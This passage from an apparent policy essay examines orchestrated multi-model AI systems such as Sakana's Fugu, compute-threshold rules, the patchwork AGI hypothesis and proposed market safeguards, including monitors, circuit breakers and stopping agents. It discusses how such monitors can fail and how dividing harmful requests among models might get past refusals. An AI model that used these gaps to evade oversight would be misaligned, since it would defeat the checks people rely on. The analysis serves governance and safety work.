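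A varied pool of models protects against the loss of one provider much better than against a decision that affects them all. Suppose each of the three providers had a 10% chance of cutting off foreign users in a given year. If these events were independent, Fugu would have a 27% chance of losing at least one provider, but only a 0.1% chance of losing all three. A single order covering every American frontier model would remove all three, however well Fugu chose among them.

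Losing even one provider could make a combination of models much less capable. Fugu relies mostly on GPT-5.5 for Terminal-Bench and on Gemini for GPQA. Orchestrator-8B likewise did much worse on two of its three benchmarks without GPT-5 and the rest of its usual pool.

Customers also have less control over the pool of models than "swappable" suggests. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*, they can exclude models from plain Fugu but not from Fugu Ultra or Fugu Max, whose pools are fixed. When a new frontier model comes out, Sakana AI expects to take about two weeks to train and test an updated Fugu. Sakana AI doesn't disclose which models handled a request, so customers can't tell how much of their work depends on an American provider. They also depend on Sakana AI itself, which doesn't yet offer Fugu in the European Union because it is still working to comply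 with EU rules.

The September version may be less exposed. Sakana AI describes its pool as "open and specialized models", and an export order can't recall open models that the company has already downloaded. However, the company names three models that it excludes from the pool but doesn't list the ones it includes, so outsiders can't check how far the system could run without American providers.

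Open weights alone give stronger protection than orchestration does. The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which any organisation can download. Few have the hardware to run a model with 753 billion parameters, but those that do can use it without the developer's permission.

Fugu poses a problem for controls on individual models. A government may restrict a model because of a dangerous ability, but a combination of unrestricted models may have a similar one. Sakana AI reports that Fugu Cyber, its version for computer security, scores about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview on two security benchmarks. In objecting to the June order, Anthropic said that single models already on the market, including GPT-5.5, had the ability that apparently prompted it. If so, the order's restrictions on two models would have achieved little even without orchestrators.

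### Rules based on training compute

Laws aimed at the most capable models often identify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Rule | Threshold | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 |
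| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect in 2027 |

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses a systemic risk. The developer must then assess the risks, test the model against deliberate attacks and report serious incidents. The revoked American order required developers to report to the federal government. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe a June 2026 federal order that introduced a voluntary 30-day cybersecurity review before release.

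*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why compute appeals to regulators. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need big facilities that use a lot of power. Governments can restrict access to the necessary chips, and developers can count the operations. Each training run also has one responsible company and takes place before release, when safety tests can still affect the outcome. Combining existing models offers no equivalent point for oversight, because anyone can connect three of them in an afternoon without training anything.

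Training-compute thresholds apply to single models and miss small ones. By a common estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixth of the EU threshold. Five such models, each trained from scratch, would together still fall below it, so counting the whole pipeline's training compute would not fix the problem.

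The thresholds also leave out the computation used to run a model. *Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers once, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. These numbers are illustrative. Extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds and the system can recognise a good answer, but the voting experiments and reasoning models show that a system's ability can rise substantially without more training.

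A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. Some researchers have proposed raising the EU threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶, but at that pace training compute would also grow tenfold in about 20 months. EU law allows updates to the threshold but prescribes no formula for them. Regulators also rely on developers' own compute figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

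Ansari would still keep the thresholds as a first screen, and the evidence on combinations supports keeping them. The best orchestrated systems get most of their ability from frontier models, which the thresholds are meant to cover. Screening frontier models can also give early warning about small ones. If the best model that runs on a consumer graphics card trails the frontier by six to twelve months on benchmarks, a dangerous ability found in a frontier model today could reach such hardware within about a year. A regulator that dropped the thresholds would lose some of this warning. Gundlach and colleagues argue that policy needs re-examination because cheap models will approach the best ones in ability. If they are right, the warning will become less valuable as the gap narrows.

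*Beyond Training* also assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of a model after training. For 15 of them, a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. The ratings are mostly Ansari's own, but a second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five. For the 15, Ansari assumes that the company running the model cooperates. None of the 20 is adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the models itself. Because the measures mostly work through commercial providers, they could help with small orchestrators over frontier models and with frontier-led systems, but would do little about an all-small pipeline on somebody's own computer.

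### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear as a "patchwork" of less general agents that pass work to one another. They define AGI as a system that can do any task humans routinely do. Developers usually expect it to arrive as a single model that they can test before release.

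Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a group of agents that writes a financial report. One agent plans the work, another finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses them. Together they can write a report that none of them could write alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect many such groups to form because a frontier model costs too much for most tasks, which creates demand for cheaper specialists. Common standards for communication between agents make the specialists easier to combine. General ability could then build up gradually, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. The network might have no single owner, and people might not notice its general ability at first.

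The patchwork account differs from Drexler's account of AI services mainly in its emphasis on safety. If a patchwork of models has no overall designer, nobody is responsible for testing it as a whole.

The hypothesis is plausible, but experiments give it only limited support. The best evidence comes from the finance tasks of Kim and colleagues, where an orchestrator with workers easily beat a single agent. However, the orchestrator and its workers all ran on the same model, so the gain came from dividing the work rather than from combining different specialists. The economic argument also has a weakness, since Pan and colleagues found that many teams had little reason to save money on frontier models.

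Current combinations also rely heavily on one strong model at a time. Fugu-Ultra spread its work evenly across three frontier models on Humanity's Last Exam, but sent most mathematics questions to GPT-5.5 and most chemistry and biology questions to Gemini. Tomašev and colleagues would identify a patchwork AGI by whether it routinely succeeds, across a wide range of subjects, at tasks that none of its members can do alone. Fugu-Ultra's small leads over its best worker models fall far short of that, though they are little evidence of what a much larger network could do.

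### Proposed safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade services in a controlled market, with four layers of protection.

- The market's design limits what agents can do. Each agent has a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, and can use only the tools and data its role requires. Before a risky job, it may have to deposit money that it loses if it misbehaves. Automatic "circuit breakers" slow or stop activity that grows too quickly.
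- Every agent has to meet basic safety standards before it joins. It must resist attacks, for example, and authorised people must be able to stop it, including any work it has passed to others.
- Monitors look for warning signs in the whole network, such as a stable group of agents that exchange a great deal of information and together gain new abilities.
- Regulators provide liability rules, insurance, international standards and limits on the concentration of computing power.

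Each layer is meant to catch dangerous events that the others miss. If each of the four missed 10% of these events independently, only one in 10,000 would get past all four, but if they all missed the same events, one in ten would. Shared failures are a realistic concern if the same kind of language model powers the agents, the judges that assess their work and the monitors.

Tomašev and colleagues discuss several difficulties themselves. A market cut off from the outside world would be safer but of little use, and every useful connection is a possible route for harm. People can approve important actions, but agents may produce too many for anyone to check. Safety measures take time and money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones unless customers pay more for certified safety.

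Another problem is that participation is voluntary. The market can expel an agent that breaks its rules, but it cannot enforce them on an agent that never joined. A company might accept identity checks to gain customers, but the owner of a private pipeline made up only of small models does not need the market. The safeguards therefore suit large networks of commercial agents better than small models on private hardware.

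### When coordination improves by itself

A group can get better results even if none of its members becomes more capable. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, models this with a simple game and connects the result to patchwork AGI. Two agents each choose "Go" or "Defer". If both go, each loses one point. If both defer, each gets three. If only one goes, it gets six and the other gets two. Agents that choose independently settle on going half the time and average 2.5 points each, while agents that can tell whose turn it is to go average four.

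In the model, each agent's past choices shape an identity, and other agents receive a noisy signal of it. Stable roles emerge when the product of four quantities exceeds one: how long identities last, how well agents interpret the signal, how accurately it travels and how strong the shared conventions are. If the platform increases the signal's contribution by 50%, a product of 0.8 rises to 1.2 and roles begin to form. A test of one agent in isolation could miss this change because the agents are no better at interpreting signals than before.

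Roles may appear one after another or in an avalanche. Puelma Touzel finds that, before the threshold is reached, the pattern of differences between the agents' identities shows which to expect. A platform operator could therefore monitor this pattern and weaken the signal in time. This would give the monitoring layer of Tomašev and colleagues something specific to measure.

The agents in the model are equations, however, and the game rewards them only for taking complementary roles. Learning to take turns doesn't give a group knowledge of a subject such as chemistry. The model shows how coordination could improve abruptly, but it doesn't show that coordination among weak language models would produce general ability.

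### Are pipelines safer?

The position papers argue that a divided system is easier to supervise because people can inspect the work at every handover. Tomašev and colleagues likewise suggest that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, since regulators can observe exchanges between agents more easily than a model's internal workings.

The benefit depends on what the exchanges contain. Fugu-Ultra and the Conductor write their plans in ordinary language, so an inspector can read which worker received which instruction. Plain Fugu and Trinity choose a worker based on the orchestrator's internal numbers and write no explanation, so an inspector can read the workers' messages but not the decisions that connect them. Even a readable message can be misleading. A file specialist that overlooked the footnote in the invoice example would produce a table with no sign that anything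 was missing.

Specialist models offer a more dependable advantage if the system also limits their access. A drafting specialist without a payment tool can't pay anyone, whatever instructions it receives. But many specialists are general models with a narrow prompt, which limits what they are assigned to do without reducing what they are able to do. A developer can also withhold the payment tool from a general agent. Dividing a job among specialists makes it easier to give each part different permissions, but developers still have to set those permissions carefully.

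The main opposing risk is divided responsibility. Suppose the missing footnote leads to a costly order. The file specialist's developer could blame the orchestrator's vague instruction, the orchestrator's developer could blame the specialist, and the company that connected them could say it relied on both. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands" and propose records that nobody can alter, so that investigators can trace a harmful result to the decision that caused it. Such records would help most where one operator controls the whole system. When several providers are involved, each may hold only part of the evidence, and Sakana AI treats Fugu's routing as a trade secret.

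A pipeline with readable plans, strict permissions and a single accountable operator could well be easier to supervise than a general agent. A loose combination of services from several companies would probably be harder. No one has tested either conclusion by comparing accidents or misuse in pipelines and general agents.

### Testing the system as well as its models

Testing each model separately can't show whether a combination is safe. Developers don't know which other models a customer will add, and testing every possible combination is impractical. A pool of 20 models contains 1,140 different groups of three, and each group can be used with different orchestrators, prompts and tools.

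The operator of a particular system can test it as a whole. A useful test would run the complete system and its strongest model alone on the same tasks, with the same tools and spending limit. The difference in their results would show what the combination adds. Testers could test dangerous abilities this way as well as useful ones, and check whether the system still refuses harmful requests after an orchestrator has divided them up. The operator would need to repeat the tests whenever the pool of models changed, which for a product like Fugu could mean every time a major model comes out.

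For downloadable small models, this kind of test has to come before release. A developer could test a new model as a worker and as an orchestrator alongside the best open models already available, since users could combine them in the same way once the model is released. Such tests would still not cover specialists and orchestrators that other people build later, when the developer could no longer withdraw the model.
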